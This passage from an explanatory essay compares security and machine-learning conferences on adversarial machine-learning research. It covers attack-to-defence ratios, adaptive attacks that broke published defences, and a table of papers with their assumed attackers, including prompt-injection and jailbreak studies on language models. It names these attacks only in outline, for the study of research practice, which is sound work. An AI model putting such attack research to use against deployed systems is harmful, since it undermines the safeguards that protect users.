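Other figures from the study fit the suspicion less well. About 80% of the security papers reported an attack success rate, compared with 65% of the AI papers, though the security papers may have reported other measures alongside this simple score. The security papers were also less likely to report the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs (39% compared with 48%), which readers need to tell whether a defence has damaged the model.

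A paper can also consider an adaptive attacker without testing against a good one. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got past thirteen image defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, even though the original evaluations had attempted adaptive attacks. A count based only on whether papers mention such attacks would have included all thirteen.

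The clearest difference is that security venues publish a higher proportion of attacks than AI venues do. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) sorted the papers cited in 16 surveys of AI security and privacy into attacks and defences. Those from security conferences and journals included 189 attacks and 90 defences, about two to one, while those from AI venues were almost even, at 332 attacks and 297 defences. Each of the four leading security conferences had more attacks than defences, while NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR each had slightly more defences.

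Zhang attributes this to reviewers holding defences to a higher standard, since an attack paper needs only one success. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) goes further and argues that early failures have made researchers too distrustful of new defences. It describes defenders who asked reviewers how to design a stronger adaptive attack and received no answer.

If security reviewers are harder on defences, machine learning conferences may have accepted more weak ones. That would fit the suspicion, but Zhang didn't record how well any of the papers tested their claims. The surveys' topics also affect the ratios, since a survey of one kind of attack cites many attacks. AI conferences also differ widely, so it is hard to treat "machine learning conferences" as one culture. The computer vision conference CVPR had 4.6 attacks for every defence, a more lopsided ratio than at any of the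 four security conferences.

Even a large, consistent difference would not prove that reviewers caused it, because researchers choose where to submit. A team that starts with a bank's fraud problem will probably send its paper to a security conference, and would have described the attacker carefully wherever it published.

### Where the corrections appeared

Machine learning conferences also published much of the criticism of their own field. In 2018, ICML published the study in which Athalye and colleagues broke defences from ICLR papers. In 2026, it accepted the paper in which Rando and colleagues argue that research on attacking language models is making no progress. That paper doesn't improve on any benchmark score, so ICML's reviewers evidently accept other kinds of contribution. But a conference can publish many weak papers and a few good corrections, and nobody has counted how many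 of each appeared at either type of conference.

The dozen works below, all discussed earlier, illustrate how little one can tell about the assumed attacker from where a work was published. They aren't a representative sample. "Preprint" means the version posted online names no conference or journal, though one may have published the work since.

| Work | Where it appeared | Assumed attacker |
|---|---|---|
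| Athalye and colleagues | ICML 2018 | Knows the whole defence, but may change an image only within a set limit |
| HarmBench | ICML 2024 | Wants harmful content and mostly uses ready-made methods |
| Jain, Hartmann and Li | ICML 2026 | An AI system that learns from each response over 15 rounds |
| Rando and colleagues | ICML 2026 | None in particular; discusses how researchers define attackers |
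| Grosse and colleagues | USENIX Security 2024 | Attackers from earlier research, compared with the access outsiders have in industry |
| Evertz and colleagues | NDSS 2026 | In the experiment described above, someone who wants a secret key |
| Apruzzese and colleagues | IEEE SaTML 2023 | Phishers and spammers who use whatever works |
| *Wild Patterns* | *Pattern Recognition*, a journal, 2018 | Varies by goal, knowledge and freedom to change the data |
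| Gilmer and colleagues | Preprint, 2018 | Five kinds, from one who makes invisible changes to one who may submit anything |
| Evtimov and colleagues | Preprint, 2020 | Someone attacking a product with millions of users |
| Neel Jain and colleagues | Preprint, 2023 | Knows the parameters of the models used in the defence |
| Nasr and colleagues | Preprint, 2025 | Has ample computing power and anything from full access to the model's responses alone |

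The attackers in the four ICML papers alone range from one with a strict limit on pixel changes to one who revises injections after each failure. At the security conferences, Grosse and colleagues compared attackers with industry practice, whereas Evertz and colleagues did not say why the attacker in their experiment wanted the key.

Many people also publish and meet on both sides of the supposed divide. The IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML) is for work that belongs to both fields. Zhang counts it among the top security and privacy venues, although its subject is machine learning. Apruzzese and colleagues presented their study of real phishers there in 2023.

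Researchers from both fields have also met at Dagstuhl, a German centre that hosts week-long computer science seminars. One seminar was on the security of machine learning and included a talk called "Where ML Security Is Broken and How to Fix It". Four people wrote the seminar's summary, including Biggio, Carlini and Laskov, whose PDF detector had seemed so robust in 2013.
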